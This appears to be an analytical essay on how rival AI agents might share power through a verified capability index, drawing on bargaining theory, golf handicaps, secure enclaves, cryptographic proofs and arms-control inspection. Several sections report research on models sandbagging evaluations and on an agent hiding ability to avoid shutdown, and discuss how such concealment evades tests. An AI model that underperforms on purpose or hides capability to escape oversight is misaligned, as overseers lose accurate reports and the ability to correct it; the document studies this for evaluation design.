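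Suppose that each side could predict the other's arms exactly and that a deal was certain. Neither side would use its weapons, so either could save money by secretly building fewer than its rival expected. The rival might then do better to fight. Meirowitz and Ramsay write in *Investing in Failure* that, in Meirowitz and Sartori's models, there is a risk of war if and only if the sides choose their arms unpredictably.

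Meirowitz and Ramsay illustrate this with two countries that secretly decide whether to arm and then receive a proposal to split a prize equally. Unarmed countries accept the proposal and armed ones fight. Suppose the prize is 100 units and arming costs 18. Before subtracting that cost, an armed country gets 70 units against an unarmed one, which gets 20, and two armed countries get 30 each. If neither country ever armed, either could gain by arming, getting 70 − 18 = 52 instead of 50. If both always armed, either could gain by not arming, getting 20 instead of 30 − 18 = 12. If the countries behave alike, each must therefore arm some of the time, which is 20% with these numbers. War breaks out whenever at least one country is armed, so its probability is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

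Reliable measurement would end guessing about strength, and Lindsey notes that peace is possible in Meirowitz and Sartori's model if states can reveal their strength perfectly. This may not hold in general, because countries in Jackson and Morelli's model sometimes went to war even though they could see each other's arms. It also requires states to want to reveal their strength. In ordinary bargaining models, strong sides prove that they are strong, so others can infer that a side without proof is weak. But a member that is hiding its strength wants the others to think it is weak.

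### Whether AI systems hold back

AI systems underperform when experimenters give them a reason. In *Propensities Please* (2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues gave the openly available model Kimi K2.6 a set of data analysis questions. It never underperformed when the questions came without comment, but it underperformed on 43% of them when a note said that evaluators would treat strong results as a sign of danger. After the researchers taught the model that evaluators really would penalise high scores, the figure rose to 96%.

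The researchers had also instructed the model to act covertly, and they found no faked good behaviour in 13 unmodified models. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often models hide ability of their own accord. It is better evidence that belief in the penalty matters, because before the extra teaching the model had often doubted the note and answered honestly. Members of an agreement would have no such doubts about dues and restrictions they had negotiated themselves.

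*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites earlier controlled experiments in which some models underperformed without being explicitly told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that reasoned better and followed instructions more closely were more likely to underperform when asked. If this holds more widely, the most capable agents may also be the best at concealing their ability.

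### Catching concealment from the scores

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which evaluators looking for hidden ability classified one of five models correctly. With more access, they classified two correctly.

Neuropsychologists test for exaggerated memory impairment by showing people pictures and later asking which of two they saw. Someone who really can't remember will guess, and will be right about half the time. The chance of getting 35 or fewer out of 100 right by guessing is about 1 in 570. Someone who scores that far below chance has almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

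*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for below-chance scores in three small language models that had been told to underperform. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would score 10%. The lowest score among the twelve combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so the test detected no underperformance. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third did get worse, but its mistakes seemed to have little to do with which answer was correct. The method detects only agents that find the right answer and avoid it.

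Two of the models could pick the least likely answer when Cacioli asked them to outright, with scores as low as 2.4%, so larger models might do it unprompted. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for unusual patterns in the answers instead of low scores.

Below-chance scores are rare even among people who fake, and clinicians usually combine several tests. Looking for such scores has a more basic weakness for an index, because a member that wants to avoid a restriction at 55 points only needs to stay at or below 55 and has no reason to score worse than chance.

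Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, work out how a rational agent would hide ability and then look for signs of that behaviour. (A bandit problem is one in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards.) Their agent faces 50 tasks that measure dangerous abilities. On each task it chooses among five actions, with average scores of 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4. It prefers high scores, but the evaluators will shut it down if its total reaches a threshold. If it stays below the threshold, it can then act freely for a further T′ tasks. Its expected payoff is

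expected reward during the evaluation + P(survival) · T′ · 78.4.

As the total approaches the threshold, the second term makes the agent give up points to protect its future, and a longer free period makes it more willing to do so.

The evaluators see only the scores. The proposed test compares how likely those scores are from this strategic agent with how likely they are from a weak agent that always takes the lowest-scoring action. No other test of the same data can separate these two cases better at a given error rate. In simulations with a lenient threshold of 500 points, the test was almost perfect however long the free period was. With a strict threshold of 100 points, it was almost useless even when the free period was only 100 tasks. A strict threshold forces a strong agent to behave like a weak one nearly from the start, so the scores contain little evidence to tell them apart.

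The calculation also requires the evaluators to know the odds of every score under both strategies. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and hide its ability in a more sophisticated way. They suggest not telling agents how strict the threshold is or how much freedom would follow. Rivals that negotiate an agreement can hardly do this, since they set the thresholds themselves and presumably hope the agreement will last. They could, however, avoid sharp thresholds and let dues rise gradually with the score. Even if A correctly found that B was hiding some ability, A would not know how much, and the share rule requires a number.

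### Paying for the best results shown

Members that can't reliably detect concealment could still make it harder. For example, they could base the index on each member's best results, so that an occasional deliberate failure would change it little. The same problem has long existed in golf, where a player with a worse record gets a larger head start, called a handicap, and so has a reason to play badly on purpose.

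The *Handicap Index Calculation* of the R&A, one of golf's governing bodies, defines a player's handicap index as the average of the best 8 of their last 20 score differentials. A score differential rates a round after allowing for the course and the conditions, and lower is better.

Suppose the best eight of a player's last 20 differentials average 10.0, and the player deliberately plays a round with a differential of 30. The new round pushes the oldest of the 20 out of the record. If that oldest round wasn't among the best eight, the index stays at 10.0. If it was, the ninth-best round replaces it. Replacing a 9.2 with a 12.4, for example, raises the index by 3.2/8, to 10.4. The 30 itself doesn't count toward the index in either case.

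Persistent cheating works better. The table shows how far the player's index rises, on average, above its honest level, assuming that honest differentials are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 strokes and that each deliberately bad round is 15 strokes worse than the honest average.

| Bad rounds among the last 20 | Average of all 20 | Best 8 of 20 | Best 8 of 20, with golf's caps |
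|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |

With up to 12 bad rounds, the record still has at least eight honest ones, so no bad round enters the average. The index rises only because there are fewer honest rounds to choose the best from. From the thirteenth bad round on, the average must include at least one, and the index rises quickly.

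Golf's caps limit how far a cheat can raise an index. They compare a new index with the player's lowest of the past year, halve any increase beyond 3 strokes, and allow no increase beyond 5. An index can fall by any amount. But a patient cheat can wait for the old low to expire and then raise the index further. The caps also don't apply until a player has 20 scores, while three rounds are enough to get an index, according to the USGA, golf's governing body in the United States, so a newcomer can start with a false one. An agreement among AI agents would have the same weakness whenever a member joined or replaced its old system with a new one that had no record.

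Golf also cuts a player's index automatically after any round at least 7 strokes better than the index implies, without requiring proof of cheating. This is a sensible feature to copy because concealment would be difficult to prove. An AI agent that suddenly did well could say that it had improved since its last test, and it might be telling the truth. Fines for concealment would require proof, so they would have to be large to make up for the low chance of getting it. In the earlier example, A gained 1.9 units per period by holding its score down to 55. If the others had a 10% chance of proving this in any period, the fine would have to exceed 19 units to deter A.

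The automatic cut deters golfers who want to keep winning from hiding their ability, since each exceptional round lowers their handicap for the next one. It would do little to deter a member that was saving its hidden strength for one decisive conflict.

Counting only the best results also rewards luck. If each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of the best 8 of 20 will typically be 1.9 points too high. This hardly matters if both members' results vary equally. If B's results vary twice as much, its score will be 3.7 points too high, and its share in the running example will rise from 40 to 41.4 units. Members could fix the number of runs in advance and subtract the expected error, but if they subtracted more for B because its results vary more, B could disguise a few deliberate failures as bad luck. Averaging all the runs would protect better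 against lucky scores but worse against concealment, so an index has to give up some protection against one or the other.

An agent that holds back on every test also escapes any rule of this kind. Golfers eventually have to play well to win anything, but an agent that wants its strength only for a conflict might never need to show it before then. The index could therefore also count good results outside the tests, such as work for paying customers. An agent would then have to give up income as well as part of its share to hide its ability.

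### A minimum without a maximum

An agent that scores 40 on a secure test has shown, barring luck, that it can score at least 40, but it may still be able to score 60. Repeating the test reduces random error but doesn't rule out concealment, because an agent that has chosen to fail can do so every time. Elicitation, the effort to bring out an agent's best performance, has the same limit. When it works, it raises the proven minimum, but when it finds nothing, either the agent has no hidden ability or the attempt failed. In their own method, Haroen and colleagues treat a change in behaviour as evidence of a hidden tendency, but don't treat the absence of a change as evidence that the model has none.

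An index of test scores therefore shows only the minimum ability of each member, but a member deciding whether to keep an agreement needs to know the maximum ability its rivals could have. If it underestimates them, it may end up in a conflict that leaves both sides worse off, as A did when B had secretly improved.

Evidence of an agent's maximum ability has to come from something other than its performance, such as a count of the chips it could run on. Such a count is reliable only to the extent that inspectors can be sure it covers everything, including any system the member never declared or tested. In November 1950, American commanders estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers were in North Korea, facing more than 440,000 United Nations troops. Over 300,000 had crossed the border, and aerial reconnaissance had failed to find most of them. The estimate would have been sound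 as a minimum, but the commanders relied on it as a maximum when they launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack defeated the offensive.

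## Verifying a score and checking that nothing was left out

A member may doubt a rival's score for three reasons. The rival may have broken the rules of the test. It may have tested a system other than the one it declared. Or the score may be genuine, but the rival may own a stronger, undisclosed system.

By late 2026, researchers had built working tools for proving how a test ran and which system took it. Ruling out an undeclared system is harder, because a member can prove all its claims about the systems it declares and still leave another out.

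### Neutral assessors

The simplest check is to have an outsider run the test, as oil exporters have done with estimates of their production capacity. But if the outsider takes a copy of each member's agent's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the agent can do, it could leak them to a rival. If the agent instead stays on its owner's machines and the outsider only sends it questions, the owner can have another system answer them.

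*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) points out that current audits of AI systems rely on contracts or manual procedures. A contract needs an enforcer, and rival agents have no authority above them to enforce one. A would also have reason to bribe the assessor, since ten false points bring it 3.6 units in every period.

### Secure hardware

Schnabl and colleagues replace most of the trust in the assessor with trust in a chip. Their method uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose encrypted memory even the machine's owner cannot read.

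1. The enclave loads software that anyone can inspect. The hardware then signs a statement of what it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract.
2. The member and the assessor check this statement. The member encrypts its weights and the assessor encrypts its questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall score. With it comes a signed certificate containing hashes of the weights, the test software and the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

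The certificate shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. Another enclave can later confirm that the model answering a user has the same hash, so a member can't test one model and deploy another under its name.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 2.2 times as much as running it on the same number of ordinary processor cores. The same work cost $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but judging by the paper's prices, that figure compares ordinary processors, without the enclave, with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues think that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

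Even at the prototype's prices, a test that used 10 million tokens would cost $580, which is negligible compared with the value of a share of power. The effect on the score is more worrying. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on a GPU. If A's score fell by the same proportion and B's stayed the same, A's share in the running example would fall from 60 to 56.7 units.

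Members also have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Members could run the test on hardware from several makers and let each rival choose which certificate to believe. But then a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights or the questions.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a manufacturer. It is data showing that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test results. The model's owner publishes a hash of the weights and proves that a model with this hash produced each answer. Anyone can then check the proofs and add up the score.

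The difficulty was the time these proofs took. A proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters, tiny by modern standards, took 2,781 seconds to produce and 2.69 seconds to verify, and each token needed a separate proof. Later systems handled larger models but remained slow. *zkComposer* (2026) found that one of them, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, more than 1,500 times as long as the 0.095 seconds needed to generate them. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated such proofs as needing further research before anyone could use them with leading models.

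Two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the same text.

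Generating proofs is too slow for a service with millions of users, but an index needs proofs only for its tests. According to *Sable* (2026), FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses, on one high-end GPU. For a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token, proving 10 million tokens of test answers would take about 25 hours. Long answers would take more time per token, because the measurement used texts of about 1,000 tokens and some of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

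FlashProve's proofs describe a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, but real systems use rounded decimals. Song notes that the two versions can diverge on long texts, so that an honest provider can't prove what its system wrote. Members could avoid this by agreeing to score the whole-number version, as long as it performs about as well.

Song's own system checks the calculations that really ran, but only a random sample of them. If a fraction σ of the work is false, k samples catch it with probability

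1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half of the work is false, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2^105. The system needs this many samples because a cheat could privately prepare many false records and submit one that happens to pass. Even after 2^64 attempts, the cheat's chance of success stays below one in a trillion.

Under the default settings, though, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. This may be acceptable for a customer worried about getting a cheaper model, since switching models changes nearly all of the work. But the check would be useless against a member whose ally supplies the few steps that solve a problem. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth means the proofs need about 6.6 times the resources and still leaves room for a good hint, so full proofs seem better suited to an index.

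*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster spot check. Committing to a whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters. But each check reveals some of the model's weights, which rivals would probably not accept.

### What a certified score leaves open

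A certificate doesn't show whether the test was any good. If an agent tampers with flawed grading software inside an enclave, the enclave will still certify the false score. It will also certify the score of an agent that failed on purpose. Many tests of agents involve tools such as web browsers, and Song's proofs, for example, don't cover whether a tool's output was true.

Enclaves and proofs can keep everything except the final score secret. This removes one reason for concealing ability, since A could use its best technique in a test without B learning how it works. But B can't read A's record to look for exploits, and people found many of the known exploits by reading such records. Members could let software inside the enclave search the record, if they could agree on the software.

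### Systems that nobody declared

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one. A country's declaration is correct if the declared material is where the country says it is, and complete if the country has no other material. Before 1991, Iraq accepted inspections of its declared nuclear sites while running a secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to look much harder for undeclared activity.

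Certifying a score gives evidence that it is correct. To check that no system was left out, members would have to look at what any hidden system would need, above all chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes two ways a member might hide a large project, either by secretly using data centres it has declared or by using ones it hasn't declared.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors can work out the most computing that the owner of a declared data centre could have used in secret. They calculate how much computing the chips could have done, then subtract the declared work they have verified, partly by rerunning some of it.

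Suppose A's chips could have performed 10 × 10^25 operations in a year, and A declares 5 × 10^25 for training and 2 × 10^25 for serving customers. This leaves 3 × 10^25 unexplained. A replies that its chips repeated many calculations to save memory, so training actually took 7.5 × 10^25. This is plausible, because chips often do this, and the paper gives an example in which it raises the count by half. But A could give the same reply if it had used the extra 2.5 × 10^25 operations to train a secret model.

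Even a small gap in the accounts of computing may matter. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 with about 1/86 of its estimated training compute, so a member that hid a little over 1% of a very large amount of training compute might be able to build a comparable system. The accounts are probably more useful for limiting how many copies of an agent a member could run, since running many copies would keep many chips busy.

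Proofs of training could make the declared part of the accounts more reliable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests one such method using the dimensions of models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up measurements of separate operations on artificial data. Even a perfect proof would show only how a member trained its declared model, not that it trained no others.

Undeclared data centres don't appear in the accounts. To find them, members would need outside evidence such as chip sales, electricity use or satellite images. A new data centre is easier to notice than a new algorithm because it takes many chips and a lot of power, but a member could also rent machines through a third party.

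### When inspection exposes weaknesses

Inspectors who see enough to verify a member's strength may also learn how to attack it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arms to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

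*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives a formal example that fits the earlier case, where B had secretly grown as strong as A. A offered B only 40 units, although B would get 45 from conflict. B could prove its strength by letting in A's inspectors, and the two would then agree on 50 units each.

But B also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find out which. If A attacked the right place, it would gain 6 units and B would lose 12, but if A attacked the wrong one, it would lose 8. Without an inspection, A would have to guess and would lose 1 unit on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection it would attack, leaving B with 38 units. B therefore refuses the inspection and fights, which is worth 45 units to B, although both sides would be better off with 50 each and no attack.

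Members can reduce this conflict by choosing what to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a declaration of what chips are doing would contain a developer's weights and algorithms, which are its core secrets, whereas a declaration of which chips it owns is less useful to a competitor. A member that expects an attack might still consider the second declaration sensitive, because an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Even so, rivals would probably find it easier to count chips than to inspect what runs on them.

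### Disclosure with conditions

B would have accepted the inspection if A could have bound itself not to attack the weak point. Di Giovanni and Clifton study agents that can do this. Each agent hands its decisions to a program that can examine the other agents' programs before it acts. If the others are the agreed programs, it reveals its agent's private information and carries out the agreement. If an agent has used a different program, the other programs reveal nothing to that agent and jointly punish it. B's program would therefore reveal B's strength only if A's program was guaranteed not to attack.

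They prove that agents of this kind can achieve any feasible set of payoffs that gives each agent, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could get if the others were punishing it. These include every efficient outcome, so the agents can avoid conflict. Van Damme and Lang's theorem does not apply because it covers agents that can only assert their private information, and these agents can prove theirs.

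The proof needs strong assumptions.

- Agents can prove the truth about their private information, and can't prove anything false.
- Each agent can bind itself to a program, and the others can see which program it has chosen.
- The agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible state of affairs is, and can all see the same random signal.

The programs could also get stuck in a loop, with A's waiting to see what B's does while B's waits for A's. Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by having the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, and at the same moments, so that the chain of mutual checking always ends. An agent can exploit this by cheating, but if the probability is 1% and no agent can ever get more than 100 units, it gains at most about 2 units on average.

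An agent that shows its program to a rival might also reveal its secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what both sides have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. An enclave that publishes only a score is a simple version of such a box.

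Di Giovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions can meet these requirements, and that separately trained agents might not understand each other's commitments. For an index, the hardest assumption to satisfy may be that agents can prove the truth about themselves. The copies in the box can show what an agent is and intends, but they can't prove that its owner has no data centre the agent doesn't know about. Conditional disclosure could make members much more willing to accept inspections, but the inspections would still have to be complete.

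### Whether better information brings peace

Verification may not be the best way to prevent conflict, even if it works. Two agents that know each other's strength exactly can still commit to incompatible demands, such as 65 units for A and 45 for B. To limit the damage, both could bargain as they otherwise would but promise to replace the fight with something less destructive if they fail to agree. This promise looks useful whether or not either side is hiding anything, so private information may not change which measures against AI conflict are most promising. An index would still need verification, because the promise doesn't determine what share each agent should get.

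Better information can also make peace less likely when only one side gets it. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two sides that keep raising the stakes until one gives in or a disaster strikes both. Each side can only estimate what winning would be worth to it. If the estimates of two similar sides improve equally, peace becomes more likely, because a side that learns it has little to gain gives in sooner and either side can end the confrontation by giving in. In one example, the value of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 times the payoff from giving in safely. The chance of peace is 29% if each side knows only the average value and 53% if each knows its own value.

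If the sides start out alike and only one of them learns slightly more, peace still becomes more likely, by about half as much as if both had learned more. If they start out different, even a small improvement on one side can make peace less likely. In another example, one side knows its own value exactly and the other knows little more than the average. The badly informed side gives in almost immediately, so peace is more than 99.99% likely. As that side learns more, it holds out longer, and the chance of peace falls, reaching 87% when both sides know everything.

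The information in this model is about a side's own gains from winning, not about its rival's strength, so the result doesn't apply directly to inspections. But a member also learns about itself from a test. If the members are already unequal, it seems safer to introduce better tests for all of them together, though Sorokin and Winter don't prove that this would help unequal sides.

### Audits and penalties

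Where full verification is impossible or too expensive, members can check some claims at random and punish false ones. Suppose a false claim gains a member g units, and an audit exposes it with probability q. If exposure costs the member both the gain and a penalty P, lying doesn't pay as long as

P ≥ g × (1 − q) / q.

A gains 3.6 units by falsely claiming ten points. If audits catch the claim one time in five, A keeps the gain four times for every penalty, so the penalty must be at least 14.5 units to outweigh the gain.

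| Chance that an audit exposes A's claim | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69.1 units |
| 10% | 32.7 units |
| 20% | 14.5 units |
| 42% | 5.0 units |
| 90% | 0.4 units |

South and colleagues propose that a model's owner record the model's answers first and prove only those that someone later challenges. On a test with 100 questions, A needs ten false answers to turn a score of 60 into 70. If its rivals pick 20 answers at random and demand proofs, they have about a 90% chance of catching at least one false answer, so a penalty of 0.4 units is enough to deter A. Proving 20 answers also takes only a fifth of the work of proving all 100. Sampling is less effective for finding a single undeclared data centre, because inspectors who search a fifth of the possible sites have only a one in five chance of finding it. Penalties therefore have to be largest for leaving something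 out.

A large penalty may be impossible to collect because A can leave the agreement instead. An honest A would lose only 5 units per period by leaving, so it will accept a 14.5-unit penalty only if it expects the agreement to last about three more periods and cares about what happens in them.

A may also guess that B won't insist. If A refuses to pay and keeps its false score, B gets 36.4 units. B would get only 35 by starting a conflict, so it does better by putting up with the lie. If B lies instead, ten false points would cut A's share to 54.5 units, just less than A would get from conflict. With these numbers, the stronger member can credibly threaten to punish the weaker one, but not the other way round.

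Each member could hand over a deposit of 15 units in advance to a custodian, or to a program that pays it out automatically after a failed audit. Nobody would then have to fight to collect the penalty, provided A couldn't take its deposit back by force. The strongest member could refuse to hand over a deposit, but an honest member would lose little by agreeing. Even if audits led to a false accusation against it 2% of the time, it would lose about 0.3 units per period on average, far less than the 5 units it gains from the agreement.

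If penalties have to stay small, the share rule has to change. *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models several agents that compete for a prize by making claims about themselves. A winner that lied can lose only part of what it has won. When there are few agents, the best rule gives the prize to the one with the highest claim but limits how high or low a claim can be. With many agents, the best rule draws the winner at random from a shortlist of those whose claims pass a threshold and some of those whose claims don't.

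Like a cap on shares, both rules stop rewarding claims above a certain level. If the penalty on A can be at most 5 units and audits catch one lie in five, the penalty deters only lies that gain A 1.25 units or less. Capping A's share at 61.25 units would keep its gain from lying within that limit. But if A really grew to more than 66.25% of the combined strength, it would do better to leave than to accept the cap.

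## Updating the index when only each agent knows how fast it is improving

An accurate score can be badly out of date a few months after the test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, from METR's tracking, that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. Suppose two agents start level, and one doubles its task length every four months and the other every seven. After a year, the faster agent can handle tasks 8 times as long as it could at the start, and the slower one 3.3 times as long. The ratio rule, applied to those lengths, would give the faster agent 71 units out of 100.

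The members therefore have to keep updating the index. Each may know something the others don't about how fast its own capability is growing, but growth can cause problems even without such private information.

### Why accurate measurement is not enough

Suppose everyone knows that A's part of the combined strength will rise from 60% to 70% by the next period and then stay there. The ratio rule will permanently cut B's share from 40 units to 30. Suppose also that the members value a unit one period away at 0.9 of a unit now, a unit two periods away at 0.81, and so on. A permanent income of one unit per period, starting now, is then worth 10 units.

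If B accepts its decline, it gets 40 units now and 30 in every later period, which is worth 40 + 0.9 × 300 = 310. If it starts a conflict now, it gets 35 units per period, which is worth 350. B therefore prefers to fight, even though every score is correct and the conflict would destroy 100 units of value. This is preventive conflict, in which a declining member fights now to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position.

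Both sides would be better off if A kept a promise to leave B's share at 40. B would get 400 units and A 600, instead of 350 and 550. But once A has 70% of the strength, it would get 65 units per period from conflict and only 60 from keeping the promise, so A would break it. Fearon names this commitment problem as a cause of war, alongside private information. In this account, the declining side fights because it expects to have to accept a worse peace later, not because it expects to be attacked. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to states racing towards superintelligence and describes commitment problems as the more dangerous of the two.

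In Fearon's model, A makes a demand in each period, and B accepts it or fights. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, δ the value of a unit one period later, and c_B the total cost of war to B, measured in periods' worth of the whole stake. B attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

B's losses of 5 units per period are worth 50 units in all, so c_B is 0.5. The left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.005, so B attacks.

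Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Let M_A and M_B be what each side can secure by fighting, and V the value of everything there is to divide, now and later. No credible deal can prevent conflict if

δM_A(next period) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, A can secure 550 units now and 650 in the next period, so the left side is 585 − 550 = 35. The right side is 1,000 − 900 = 100. Since 35 is less than 100, a peaceful deal is possible under this condition. A would have to grow from 60% to more than about 77% in a single period to rule out a deal.

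The two results differ because Fearon's A can demand whatever it likes after it has grown. It will take 75 units and leave B with 25, which is all B could get by fighting then. Even if A gave B all 100 units in the first period, B would expect only 325 in total. Powell's condition allows for any later division that A would accept rather than fight, including those that leave B with up to 35. Whether A's growth leads to conflict therefore depends on who controls the resource. If A can take more and leave B to decide whether to fight, Fearon's result applies. If a neutral program pays out the shares and A can get more only by starting a conflict itself, a deal is possible.

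### What conflict has to settle

Both conditions assume that conflict permanently fixes a division based on today's strengths. If A could recover and keep growing after a conflict, B would have less reason to start one. Suppose the conflict held B's income at 35 units for n periods, after which it fell to 25 to match A's new strength. B would then expect 350 − 100 × 0.9ⁿ units, which exceeds 310 only if n is at least 9. The effect might well last that long if B destroyed or captured A's data centres. If A's growth came from a better training method, A would still know the method afterwards, and the effect might wear off much sooner.

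A larger share can also make an agent stronger, because the agent can use the added computing power to improve and then claim even more at the next update. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which territory has this effect. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength, the states never fight, and the weaker one gives way step by step. War can follow if strength jumps at some point, for example when one side gains a mountain pass. Powell finds that if war destroys a fraction d of the stake, fighting is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d). Conflict between A and B destroys a tenth of the stake, so the jump would have to be at least about 11 percentage points. Powell considers jumps of that size unlikely with territory. They seem more plausible for AI agents, if a certain amount of computing power is enough to train a new generation of systems and slightly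 less is not.

### When only A knows whether it is growing

Now suppose B thinks A will reach 70% by the next period with probability π and will otherwise stay at 60%. Accepting the current shares is worth 310 units to B if A grows and 400 if it doesn't, or 400 − 90π on average. Conflict is still worth 350, so B prefers conflict when π exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

If A isn't growing, it would like to prove it, because it would lose 50 units in a conflict. It can show B an unchanged test score, but if A were growing, it could produce the same score by testing last month's system or holding back on the test. Since a test shows only the minimum an agent can do, B would need other evidence, such as records of how A has been using its chips.

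Better information won't always prevent a fight. Powell notes that British leaders made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. War came when they had become fairly confident that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him. An accurate report that A was growing would similarly raise π to 1 and make B fight, unless the members had already agreed on something better for B than the ratio rule.

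The agents in these examples grow without choosing to, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make. It then matters whether rivals can see the choice. Suppose, in a simple game, that A can grow only by spending 45 units at the start. If B can see the investment, it will fight as soon as A makes it. A would get 550 − 45 = 505 units by investing and 600 without investing, so it doesn't invest and there is peace.

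If B can't see whether A invests, A can't always hold back in equilibrium, because B would have no reason to fight and A could gain 45 units by investing secretly. A can't always invest either, because B would always fight. In equilibrium, A invests with probability 5/9 and B starts a conflict with probability 1/2. A then expects 575 units whether or not it invests, and B expects 350 whether or not it fights. In 4/9 of the conflicts, A had not invested, which is the danger of hidden investment that Debs and Monteiro describe.

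*Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Most models assume that states know how power will shift, but in this one they have to estimate it from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict, and tests on data about power shifts and wars between states support this result. In the running example, B tolerates an expected fall in its share of up to about 5.6 units. If A's score has just risen by 10 points and B treats half of the next predicted rise as noise, B expects to lose 5 units and keeps the peace. This is less reassuring if the agents have improved steadily in the past, since B would then have good reason to expect more improvement.

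### Holding back results to protect future terms

An agent may also hide its growth because a good result today will bring it worse terms tomorrow. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), with a planner who pays a manager a bonus for beating a target and then raises the target if the manager does well. Suppose the bonus is β units per point above the target, and after each period the target moves by a fraction λ of the gap between the result and the old target. An extra point this period earns β now but makes all later targets harder to beat. Its net value is

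β(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δλ).

With δ at 0.9, a target that moves halfway to each new result cuts the reward for an extra point to 18% of β. If the target moves all the way, the reward falls to 10%.

In Weitzman's model, the rule for moving the target is fixed and everyone knows it. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who can't commit to future terms and revises them after seeing each result. If an efficient firm performs well, the planner learns that it is efficient and sets tougher terms, so the firm may imitate an inefficient one unless the planner pays it a lot to reveal its efficiency early.

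The ratchet effect doesn't apply to the basic ratio rule, under which a higher score brings a larger share both now and later. It would apply if the members tried to encourage progress by rewarding improvement over an agent's own previous score, or if dues and restrictions rose faster than shares. It would also apply if B took any rise in A's score as a sign of more to come. Suppose A has grown from 60% to 62%. A gains 2 units by showing this now instead of in the next period, but would lose 50 in a conflict. If waiting a period would avoid the suspicion, A should wait whenever showing the rise would add more than 4 percentage points to the chance of conflict. B would then have even more reason to distrust a flat score.

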